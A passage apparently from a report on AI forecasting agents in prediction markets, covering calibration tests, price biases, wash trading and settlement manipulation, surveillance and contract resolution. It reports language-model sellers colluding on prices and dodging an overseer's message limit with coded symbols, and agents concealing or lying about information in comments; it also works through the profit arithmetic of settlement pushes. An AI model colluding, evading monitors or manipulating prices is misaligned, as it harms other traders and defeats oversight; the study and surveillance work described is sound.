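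The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and eight models, ranging from the very small gemma3:4b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams had three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. In the typical market, the final price implied a probability for the correct outcome of nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the hard one and 50% in the very hard one.

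In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in every version except the very hard one. There, the share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30.3% for all the January teams to 10.4%, but the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. An undecided price does less damage than a confident error, but a reader can't tell whether a price of 0.50 means that the event is uncertain or that the traders failed to combine what they knew.

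Galanis notes that people reach a similar limit in comparable experiments. The puzzles also differ from real forecasting questions, which traders could rarely answer with certainty even if they pooled all their information. The main lesson for real markets is that giving agents different information helps only if they can infer one another's information from their trades.

Galanis tested whether a manipulated price would do lasting harm by setting the starting price at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. On average, the starting price made no difference. In the very hard version, there was weak evidence that markets that started closer to the truth ended further from it.

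Galanis gave no agent an outside reward for distorting the price, but agents that traded more than once could gain by misleading the others, because they would make more from their private information if they hid it until a later round. Some prompts told agents to maximize profit over all rounds and to consider how each trade would affect the others' beliefs, but these instructions had no detectable effect on accuracy. Galanis also used a language model to classify the agents' public comments as revealing, withholding or lying about what they knew. The agents were most secretive in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they would trade again. Galanis takes this as evidence that they were not planning ahead.

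More rounds and the chance to post public comments made no detectable difference to accuracy either. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the first wave had found. Their prices did not improve, and they concealed more of their information in public comments.

### Agents that follow the price

An agent's agreement with the market is evidence of accuracy only if the agent reached its forecast without using the price. Suppose an agent's own estimate is 20 points too high, but it gives that estimate a weight of 20% and the market price a weight of 80%. If the price is correct, the agent's final forecast is only 4 points too high. A reviewer might conclude that the agent forecasts well, when it mostly copies the price. If many agents do this, their agreement may also make the price look more trustworthy.

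An agent's forecasts can follow market prices even if the agent never sees the current price. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and rewarded them for forecasts close to the market price. Levy chose prices because single outcomes are a noisy training signal. For example, a model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six still gets a poor reward whenever a six comes up.

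After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This shows that the smaller model had learned to predict prices, but doesn't show that it predicts events better. If Polymarket's prices are systematically too high for some type of question, training a model to predict those prices teaches it the same error, so its trades won't correct the error.

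### Calibration by topic and direction

The most direct way to find a systematic error is to compare an agent's stated probabilities with what happened. If the events it called 80% likely happened 70% of the time, it was overconfident about them. The reviewer should do this separately for each topic, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent gives an average probability of 60% to new laws passing and 40% to court challenges succeeding, and half of each happen. Its average forecast across both topics is 50%, which matches the outcomes, so it looks calibrated.

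This method needs a lot of data. Let p₀ be the claimed rate and p₁ the true rate. To detect the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the reviewer needs about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

independent forecasts. For a claimed rate of 80%:

| True rate | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | 418 |
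| 78% | about 2,500 |

An agent that trades every day could make 110 forecasts in a few months, but those forecasts may not be independent. If they come in groups of ten, with each group about a single event, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer needs 3.7 times as many forecasts, or about 400. Combining the records of fifty agents that run on the same model helps little when they all forecast the same events.

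Testing many topics also produces false alarms. A reviewer who runs separate tests at the 5% level on 20 topics has a 64% chance of flagging at least one even if the agent is perfectly calibrated. Any error found this way needs to be confirmed with new forecasts.

### Comparison with prices and human forecasters

Scoring an agent against the market on the same questions removes some of the luck from its score. If an agent says 70% and the price is 60%, the agent's Brier score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The difference between its score and the market's varies less, from −0.07 if the event happens to +0.13 if it doesn't. A reviewer can also look for patterns before any outcome is known. An agent whose forecasts are above the price on 80 of 100 questions about new laws disagrees with the market systematically, although the market could be wrong.

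Human forecasts are a useful check on models, even when the two are similarly accurate, because people may make different errors. On Spiro's questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, while the three models did worse, scoring between 0.161 and 0.183. Those models were given only the question and its background text, and newer systems come much closer to human accuracy.

That advantage disappears if the people rely on the same models. Spiro checked 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did not move towards the models' forecasts by more than new evidence could explain. But the later forecasts date from early 2023, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

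A second language model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. The problem was worse when both models came from the same developer.

### Consistency tests

Some errors are visible as soon as an agent answers several related questions, because its probabilities contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions that any sensible set of forecasts must meet. The agent's answers in this table are invented.

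| Check | Condition | An agent that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that a bill passes, 50% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 60% that a bill "passes", 48% that it "wins approval" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 30% that a candidate wins the election, 25% that she is on the ballot |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% and 40% for two events, 70% for at least one, 30% for both |

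A trader who acted on the first row's forecasts would pay up to 60 cents for YES and 50 cents for NO, and could therefore spend $1.10 on a pair that always pays $1. The reviewer knows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. A language model's forecasts also vary from run to run, so the reviewer needs to run each question several times before counting a small gap as a contradiction.

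These tests can be run before outcomes are known, which makes them especially useful for questions that won't settle for years. But an agent that answers 50% to everything in the table would pass every check, including the one for consequences. An agent can also make its answers consistent without making them more accurate. Shared errors are particularly hard to catch this way, because fifty agents that all overestimate the chance of a recession can each be consistent.

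### Why profit rankings mislead

An agent can rank high by profit without having good judgement. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) estimated the trading profits of 1,541,104 Polymarket wallets. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89.2% of all the profits. Large stakes could produce much of that concentration, and with so many wallets, some will do well by luck. If 10,000 traders with no skill each bet on ten coin flips, about ten will win every bet.

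Jia and Sun selected wallets for study using several criteria, including a minimum of 20 events in 180 days and a correct choice on at least 65% of them. A trader with no skill who bought 20 contracts at 50 cents each would reach 65% about 13% of the time. One who bought only contracts at 90 cents would nearly always reach it, since about 90% of them should pay out. Jia and Sun also required a profit, and they note that such thresholds don't prove skill.

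A better test accounts for the price of each bet and treats linked bets as one piece of evidence. In simulations by Jia and Sun, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the traders labelled skilled had no skill when the test ignored links between events. When the test allowed for those links, the share was between 0.4% and 0.6%. Real markets are harder to analyse because the tester has to work out which events are linked.

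The same problem makes groups of similar agents look impressive. If fifty wallets run the same agent and all profit from one election, a profit ranking lists fifty successful traders, but their profits should count as only one successful forecast.

### Biases in the market price

The market price is an imperfect standard because it has systematic errors of its own, such as the overpricing of longshots (contracts on unlikely events). *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate the returns buyers would have made by holding their purchases to settlement. The result for longshots depends on how the purchases are weighted.

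| What gets equal weight | Return on contracts below 10 cents | Return on contracts at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event (a group of related contracts) | +4.1% | Positive |

Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, such as an election with one for each candidate, and in events that attracted the most money. Giving each event equal weight reduces the influence of both kinds of event. The 19.3% loss is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. In sports markets, longshots made money whether the researchers weighted them by dollar or by contract.

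An operator therefore shouldn't lower every cheap contract's price by the same proportion. The bias is also small in absolute terms. A loss of 19.3% on a 5-cent contract means the true chance is about 4%, and a reviewer would need roughly 2,700 independent contracts to tell 4% from 5% with the test above. An agent that gives longshots slightly lower probabilities than the market does may be correcting this bias.

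### Varied models

Using different models is the remedy with the most evidence, but the benefit is modest. In tests by Begin and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying the randomness of the copies' output had a similar effect on correlation but made them less accurate.

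Forecasts of real events provide similar evidence. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that the best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to spread them over four models. The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best group. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of a question that a varied group with an average accuracy of 72% answers correctly, while a group with an average of 81% gets it wrong because almost all its GPT models make the same error.

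Mixing models does not guarantee a stable price. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents predicted the price of an asset worth 60, in a market where higher predictions raised the price. Mixed groups sometimes kept the price near 60 and sometimes pushed it above 300, even when only a minority of the models formed bubbles on their own. Some of the more advanced models began to follow the trend when others did. An event contract can't rise above $1 and eventually settles, which limits such bubbles, but the same behaviour could distort its price for months.

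### Forecasts before prices

An exchange or operator could require each agent to record a forecast before it sees the price. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In the simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, markets corrected more of an artificial price change when traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs. But in ForecastGym, the Gemini model forecast better when it saw the price, so hiding the price altogether would probably make the final forecasts worse.

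Agents can avoid this trade-off by recording one forecast before they see the price and another afterwards, as in the transport bill example. Reviewers can test the first as an independent estimate, and the agent can trade on the second. The operator also has to keep betting odds out of the search results. None of this helps if fifty agents share a model that makes the same mistake without seeing the price, or one that learned from market prices in training.

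### Limits on combined positions

Position limits on individual accounts don't cap the total that agents can bet on a shared error. Fifty agents with a limit of $1,500 each can together put $75,000 into a market. American futures rules combine accounts under common control when they apply position limits, but agents with different owners can still share a model. An exchange could set a combined limit for agents with the same model label or very similar trading histories, though nobody appears to have tested this.

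Suppose similar agents supply 40% of the money in a market and value a contract 10 points too high, while everyone else is right on average. The price is then 4 points too high. A combined limit that reduces the agents' share to 10% cuts the error to 1 point. But if the agents are right and everyone else is 10 points too high, the same limit increases the error from 6 points to 9.

A limit on the agents' combined position improves the price only when the agents are more wrong than the other traders, and an exchange usually won't know in advance whether they are. A strict limit makes most sense where calibration tests have already found a shared error. Elsewhere, the exchange could respond to a large combined position by checking a few of the agents' reasoning records for a common mistake.

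## Manipulation by automated traders and how surveillance finds it

Fifty accounts may trade alike because they share an honest mistake, or because one person is using them all to make a market look busy. An exchange has to use its records to tell these cases apart, and most manipulation resembles some ordinary way of trading.

| Form of manipulation | What the manipulator wants | What the records show | Harmless behaviour that looks similar |
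|---|---|---|---|
| Trades between linked accounts | A higher volume figure | Accounts that keep opening and closing positions with each other | Market making |
| Orders placed to be cancelled | A better price for a trade on the other side | Large orders that vanish once the account has traded | A market maker updating its offers |
| Coordination among agents | More profit per trade | Unusually wide price gaps or timid trading | Similar programs with similar costs |
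| Action on the event or its data source | A winning contract | Unusual activity just before settlement | Hedging, or a reaction to news |

### Trades between linked accounts

In November 2024, two Polymarket accounts, MAY175 and MAY176, passed the same 7,291 NO contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. The contracts concerned the Republican margin of victory in Pennsylvania and cost about $7,200. The trades added more than 650,000 contracts to the market's volume, while outsiders made only two trades.

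This is wash trading, in which accounts with a common owner, or partners working together, trade without changing their overall position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025, describes this case and several motives for inflating volume. Polymarket has confirmed that it will give tokens to users, and some people trade heavily hoping to receive more. Its home page also ranks markets by recent volume, and readers may take high volume as a sign that many people support a price.

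The scheme costs even less with low-priced contracts. At a tenth of a cent each, $1,000 buys a million contracts, which Polymarket shows as $1 million of volume because it counts each contract traded as $1.

A simple test for wash trading looks for contracts that return to the account where they started. Manipulators can avoid it by passing contracts along a chain of accounts, and an outsider sometimes breaks the circle by accepting an offer meant for a partner. Sirolly and colleagues instead look for groups of wallets that rarely trade with anyone else. Their method has four steps:

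1. Find the markets where a wallet closed its position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of its largest holding. The wallet's starting score is the share of its volume in those markets.
2. Replace each wallet's score with the average of two numbers: its own starting score and the average score of its trading partners, weighted by volume. Repeat until the scores stop changing.
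3. In each market, choose the cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates suspected wallets from the rest. If suspected wallets do more than 10% of their trading with outsiders at every cutoff, flag nothing.
4. Flag a trade only if both wallets score at least as high as the cutoff.

The second step is what usually clears market makers. They close their positions constantly, but many of their customers don't.

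| Wallets | Starting score | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked wallets that trade only with each other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A market maker that always closes its positions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Its customers, who hold every contract to settlement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The method is less reliable when programs trade mainly with other programs. If the market maker's customers had a starting score of 0.8 because they also closed most of their positions, the final scores would be 0.93 and 0.87. In a market with no other traders, the method would flag every trade, even though nobody had colluded. This risk will grow as more trading becomes automated.

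The method can also miss wash trading, as it did with a wallet called monasa. The wallet sold 12,000 contracts to three other wallets and bought them back, then did the same with a new trio, 280 times in a few hours. It held at least 3,000 contracts throughout, then sold its whole position to outsiders over nine days. A human investigator would have had little doubt that this was wash trading, because monasa's 1,811 trading partners in two markets had all opened their accounts within the same 18 minutes.

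The method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and 14% of the wallets. The weekly share of volume flagged peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. The flagged share was highest in sports markets, at 45%, compared with 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check these figures against, so the error rate is unknown. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) noted that the study had not been peer reviewed. Other evidence supports the main finding. Some flagged wallets sent money directly to each other or had matching names, and 200 wallets whose names began with MAY traded 116 million contracts for a combined loss of $57.86. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier analysis by the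 research firm Chaos Labs, which used a different method and attributed about a third of volume in the presidential market to likely wash trading. Wash trading was clearly common, but the 25% figure could be several points off in either direction.

Wash trades can inflate a market's volume without moving its price. They mainly harm people and agents who treat volume as a sign of reliability. An AI forecasting agent that gives more weight to prices in busy markets, for example, would put too much trust in prices from markets where wash trades inflated the volume.

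### Orders placed to be cancelled

Records of completed trades don't reveal spoofing, such as the large buy orders that the agent in the earlier example cancelled as soon as it had sold. Polymarket's blockchain contains only completed trades, and its data feed shows the total size of the offers at each price but not who placed or cancelled them. Investigators therefore need the exchange's own order records to investigate thoroughly.

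Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so the timing of cancellations is a better sign of manipulation than the cancellation rate. If an account makes 40 sales and cancels 40 large buy orders in one day, the five seconds after each sale add up to 200 seconds, or 0.23% of the day. If the cancellations were unrelated to the sales, there would be about a 91% chance that none of them fell within those 200 seconds. If 35 of the cancellations fall within them, the account is almost certainly cancelling because it has sold.

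An account that cancels a buy order just after selling may still be honest. A market maker that has just sold at 51 cents may decide that the contract is worth more and replace its offer to buy at 49 cents with one at 50. Surveillance staff can check the size of the account's orders and what it does next. A market maker normally posts a new offer to buy within seconds, and its buy and sell offers are of similar size. A manipulator's buy order is many times the size of its sales, and after cancelling it the manipulator doesn't post another until it has more to sell.

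Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how common manipulation by automated traders is in event contracts. Even a clear pattern of manipulative trading may not meet the legal test of intent if a program discovered it by trial and error.

### Coordination among agents

Competing agents can all make more money by competing less. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, could each trade one lot of an unspecified metal in each of 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

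In the basic version, sellers could send each other messages. The researchers also ran sessions without messages, sessions where an overseer read the messages, and sessions where a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with low profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
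| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they made less money. Dividing total profit by average profit per lot suggests they sold about 43 lots, compared with about 80 without messages. The confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap, and there were only ten sessions of each kind, so the difference in trade prices could be due to chance.

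Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect, and the overseer did almost nothing to offset it. The high prices may not all reflect collusion, because the note told each seller to protect its margins, which a seller could do without coordinating. An exchange has good reason to request the operator's instructions whether or not the sellers colluded.

The overseer's main sanction was a five-character limit on messages. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a suggestion to lower prices. Monitoring one channel may therefore lead agents to change how they use it rather than stop coordinating. The experiment used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may behave differently.

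Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a securities market with a market maker, uninformed traders and several traders with private information about an asset's value. Each informed trader used reinforcement learning, trying different order sizes and coming to favour those that had been profitable. The informed traders learned to trade more cautiously than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits and made the price less informative.

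They reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish a competitor that traded too aggressively by trading aggressively themselves for a while. When there was more random trading, aggressive orders sometimes lost money by chance, so the programs abandoned aggressive trading too soon to learn that it would have been profitable. An investigator would find neither messages nor retaliation in the second case.

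Kyle's model, the basis of the argument that a manipulator can improve accuracy, shows how much information the users of a price could lose through such caution. Suppose five traders learn a contract's value through research and, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 10 cents for the contract's value and 1,000 contracts for uninformed orders. If the five compete, they make about $37 together and the price reflects five sixths of the initial variance in the contract's value. If they act as one trader, they make $50 and the price reflects only half of that variance.

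Both studies are imperfect guides to event contracts. In the metal auction, buyers could not sell. On a prediction market, anyone who thinks YES is too expensive can buy NO, so a group that tries to keep the price high attracts traders who bet against it. Market-making programs could more easily maintain a wide gap between their offers to buy and sell, say 4 cents instead of 1, than a high price, until a competitor offered better prices. The simulated securities market is closer because its traders profit from information, but its programs learned by playing the same game over and over. An election happens only once, so programs would get much less practice on it than on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, of which there are 288 a day.

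Similar behaviour by several programs is weak evidence of coordination, since they may use the same model or have the same costs. An exchange can learn more from how they react when a competitor changes its prices. If a new competitor narrows the gap between its buying and selling prices to 1 cent, and the others match it only until it leaves, weak competition probably explains their usual wider gap. If the others repeatedly undercut one competitor at a loss and stop when it widens its gap again, they may be punishing it.

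### Action on the event or its data source

Traders can correct a false price by betting against it, but that doesn't work when the manipulator changes the outcome, because those who bet on the outcome that had been more likely then lose. Santos could change the outcome because he had some control over whether he attended the State of the Union address. With contracts on financial prices, anyone with enough money can try to move the price that decides the outcome.

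Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. Suppose Bitcoin starts at $100,000 and is at $99,980 with ten seconds left. A trader holding 10,000 contracts that cost 41 cents each buys enough Bitcoin to push its price up by $30, then sells it after settlement at a loss of $400. If the push raises the chance of winning from 41% to 65%, the expected payout rises by $2,400, six times the loss on the Bitcoin trade.

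*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong evidence of such pushes. It compared Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the five minutes. In the 6% of periods when the contract was still close to even odds, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods.

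Within ten seconds after settlement, about a quarter of the final price move reversed in the close periods and about a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the contract existed. Real news should change the price for longer than ten seconds, so the reversals suggest that someone was trading only to affect the settlement.

To see whether the pushes worked, Dai and colleagues selected the 10% of periods in which trading in the final ten seconds was most lopsided relative to normal trading in the same period. These periods were more common overnight and at weekends, when a given amount of money moves Bitcoin's price further. When contract prices implied at least a 90% chance for one side and the push went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

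Hedging is the most plausible innocent explanation, but it fits the trading poorly. A market maker that has sold many Up contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, so it may buy Bitcoin as protection. A small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of a contract that is almost certain to win or lose, so market makers had little to hedge in the periods where pushes caused the biggest upsets. A hedger would also buy gradually as it sold contracts, while most of this buying came in one burst at the end.

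Polymarket provided a further test on 7 August 2026, when it began settling contracts on an average price instead of the price at a single moment. From 14 August the five-minute contract used the average over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by a sixth as much.

| | February–April, single price | May–August, single price | August–October, 60-second average |
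|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in final trading imbalance compared with 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Upsets when a push opposed a side priced at 90% or more | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Upsets in normal periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

In the first two columns, the researchers measured the favoured side's price 10 seconds before settlement. In the last column, they measured it 60 seconds before, when the averaging began. Under the new rule, a large push made almost no difference to the result. The researchers also found little sign that manipulators had started to spread their trades over the full minute.

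The harm is harder to estimate. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 wallets that met both criteria, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million in those periods over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. In normal periods, the same 821 wallets made $90,000.

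Some of these wallets may have belonged to lucky traders rather than manipulators, because the test selects winners. Luck could also explain part of the fall in profits after the rule change. The researchers applied the same test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods. In an equally long period under the 60-second rule, those wallets made $8,000. The fall in upsets is stronger evidence of manipulation, because the researchers identified pushes from Bitcoin trading alone, without looking at who won or made money.

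The blockchain doesn't show how many of the wallets belonged to automated traders. The 921 wallets traded in about 20 five-minute periods a day on average. A person could manage that, but software is better suited to placing orders in the last ten seconds of a period at any hour of the night.

A longer contract is also harder to manipulate. Dai and colleagues model Bitcoin trading as a series of buy and sell orders, and find that pushing the price at the end is profitable only if buys and sells are nearly balanced. If informed traders place 20% of the orders and the rest are random, the chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred. In practice, the final trading imbalance rose by only 7% for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, with no detectable reversal.

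### From an alert to a decision

Surveillance staff have to rule out innocent explanations one by one. Suppose a contract on whether two airlines will merge normally trades about 2,000 times an hour at 40 cents. One account buys 20,000 contracts in four minutes, and the price rises to 55 cents. An investigation could go through five steps:

1. **Alert.** Software flags the purchase because it is far larger and faster than usual for this market.
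2. **Linking of accounts.** Staff look for other accounts with the same bank details, device, access key or source of money. If two linked accounts sold most of the contracts, the purchase may be a wash trade.
3. **Comparison with news times.** If a newspaper reported merger talks one minute before the first order, the buyer was probably just quick. If the report came an hour later, the buyer may have had inside information. If there was no news, staff still have to consider manipulation, private research and a mistake.
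4. **Request for records.** The operator hands over the agent's instructions, search results and reasoning record. These may show that the agent found a public court filing that no journalist had noticed, or that it misread an old article.
5. **Human decision.** A member of staff closes the case, warns the operator, freezes the account or refers the matter to the regulator.

The third step needs care with AI forecasting agents, which can read obscure sources within seconds of publication. Staff who check only major news sites will wrongly suspect these agents of trading on leaks. Staff should compare the time of the trade with the time the information first became public anywhere.

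### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest traders when manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange has 100,000 accounts and 1 in 1,000 belongs to a manipulator. A detector that catches 90% of manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 90 of the 100 manipulators and 999 of the 99,900 honest accounts. About 8% of the 1,089 flagged accounts belong to manipulators.

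| False alarm rate | Guilty share of flagged accounts if 1 in 1,000 manipulates | If 1 in 100 manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% |

An exchange that automatically slashed the bond of every flagged account in the first case would punish 11 honest operators for each manipulator. Having staff review the 1,089 alerts instead, at two hours each, would take one person more than a year.

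A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If checking for linked accounts confirms 90% of the flagged manipulators and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged honest accounts, 81 manipulators and about 50 honest accounts remain, so 62% of the remaining accounts are manipulators. A second test based on the same behaviour as the first would add much less. For example, two tests for quickly closed positions would both flag market makers.

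When an offence is common, false alarms make up a smaller share of the accounts flagged. Sirolly and colleagues flagged about 176,000 of Polymarket's 1.26 million wallets. If their method wrongly flagged 1% of innocent wallets, fewer than 13,000 of those flags, or about 7%, would be false alarms. The method's true false alarm rate is unknown.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of the amount of manipulation. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) reported that Kalshi had flagged and investigated more than 400 suspicious trades between January and mid-May 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Over six months, Kalshi's trading volume had more than tripled, and the exchange was taking more steps against misconduct. Either change could raise the count even if traders behaved no worse.

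Much of the Reuters report concerns insider trading, such as an American soldier accused of using confidential information to win $400,000 betting on the removal of Venezuela's president. Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it usually moves the price towards the truth, so the 400 trades can't all be counted as attempts to mislead people who rely on the price.

### Contracts that are hard to manipulate

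An exchange can prevent some manipulation when it writes the contract. Let K be the cost of influencing the outcome, Δ the resulting increase in the chance of winning, and N the number of contracts the manipulator holds. Each contract pays $1, so manipulation loses money on average if

N < K/Δ

In the Bitcoin example, a push cost $400 and raised the chance of winning by 24 percentage points. A limit of 1,600 contracts per trader would have made it unprofitable by capping the gain, provided the trader couldn't use several accounts. Averaging the settlement price instead raises the cost of manipulation, because a push of the same size has less effect and the trader needs a larger one.

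American law requires that contracts on regulated exchanges be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In September 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned that contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation, which exchanges must address before listing them, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A speaker can add a word to a speech for nothing, so any position limit low enough to deter manipulation would be too low to be useful. The exchange has to keep the speaker and anyone who can influence the speech out of the market, or not offer the contract.

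The Commission's final rule of December 2026 covers which event contracts the Commission can block as contrary to the public interest. Hindustan Times reports that the rule raises concerns about contracts on athletes' injuries, violence among participants and sporting events involving minors. An injury contract is an obvious target for manipulation, since one player can fake an injury. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

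The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), listed threats to market integrity, such as manipulation, as one factor in its public interest review, alongside a contract's value as a source of information and the exchange's ability to administer the contract. The review covers contracts that involve activities such as crime, war and gaming. A contract on Bitcoin's price doesn't seem to involve any of these, so the general requirement on manipulation probably matters more for it.

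Some regulated exchanges already use settlement prices that are hard to manipulate. CME Group's hourly event contracts settle on the volume-weighted average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's contracts on its Nasdaq-100 index use the price from the closing auction, which combines orders from many traders. Polymarket announced its own settlement change on 30 July 2026, a month after Dai and colleagues released the first version of their paper and two weeks after Bloomberg reported on it. The paper's evidence came from public records of Polymarket and Binance trades, which outsiders could analyse without the exchange's help.

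## Human verifiers: settling outcomes and spot-checking forecasts

A price feed can settle a contract on Bitcoin, but a person has to rule on whether two governments have reached an agreement. That ruling decides which traders lose their stakes and which forecasts count as errors, so a bad ruling can cost an accurate agent its money and make the data that reviewers use to test its calibration less reliable.

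### How Kalshi and Polymarket settle contracts

Kalshi's own staff settle its contracts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that an operations team checks each outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and that an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This is fast, and a trader who disagrees with a decision knows which firm made it, but the trader has to trust a company that also wrote the contract.

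Since 2022 Polymarket has left most rulings on its offshore platform to outsiders. It uses UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote on disputed facts. Polymarket's current rules work like this:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a new proposal, which others can also dispute.
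4. If someone disputes the new proposal, both sides present evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA's token holders vote over about 48 hours. Someone with more tokens has more votes.

A settlement that goes to a vote takes four to six days. According to Kota, about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed, so the vote matters mostly as a deterrent.

### When a challenge pays

According to Polymarket's documentation, a proposer who wins a dispute receives half of the challenger's bond. UMA's *Setting custom bond and liveness parameters* describes the same split when the challenger wins, and UMA keeps the other half. If the winner received the whole bond, someone could delay a settlement for free by disputing their own proposal.

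A challenger with a $750 bond therefore gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing. If q is the chance of winning the vote, a challenge pays on average when

375q > 750(1 − q)

which means q must exceed two thirds. The threshold stays the same for a bond of any size. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process*, a handbook for users, puts the reward at $250 instead, which would raise the threshold to 75%.

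The threshold falls if the challenger also holds contracts that a wrong ruling would make worthless. With N such contracts, each worth $1 if the challenge succeeds, it becomes

q > 750/(1,125 + N)

| Contracts the challenger holds | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 7% |

In a small market, a wrong proposal may stand because nobody has enough at stake to risk the $750 bond for disputing it. In a large market, the bond hardly discourages weak challenges, since a trader with 10,000 contracts gains on average from disputing a proposal that is 90% likely to be right.

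Proposers need to be much surer. The handbook gives their usual reward as $5, so a proposer who would lose the bond for any mistake must be more than 99.3% certain. That should discourage both people and programs from guessing.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of YES rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had not reached an official agreement. UMA's voters ruled YES. The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

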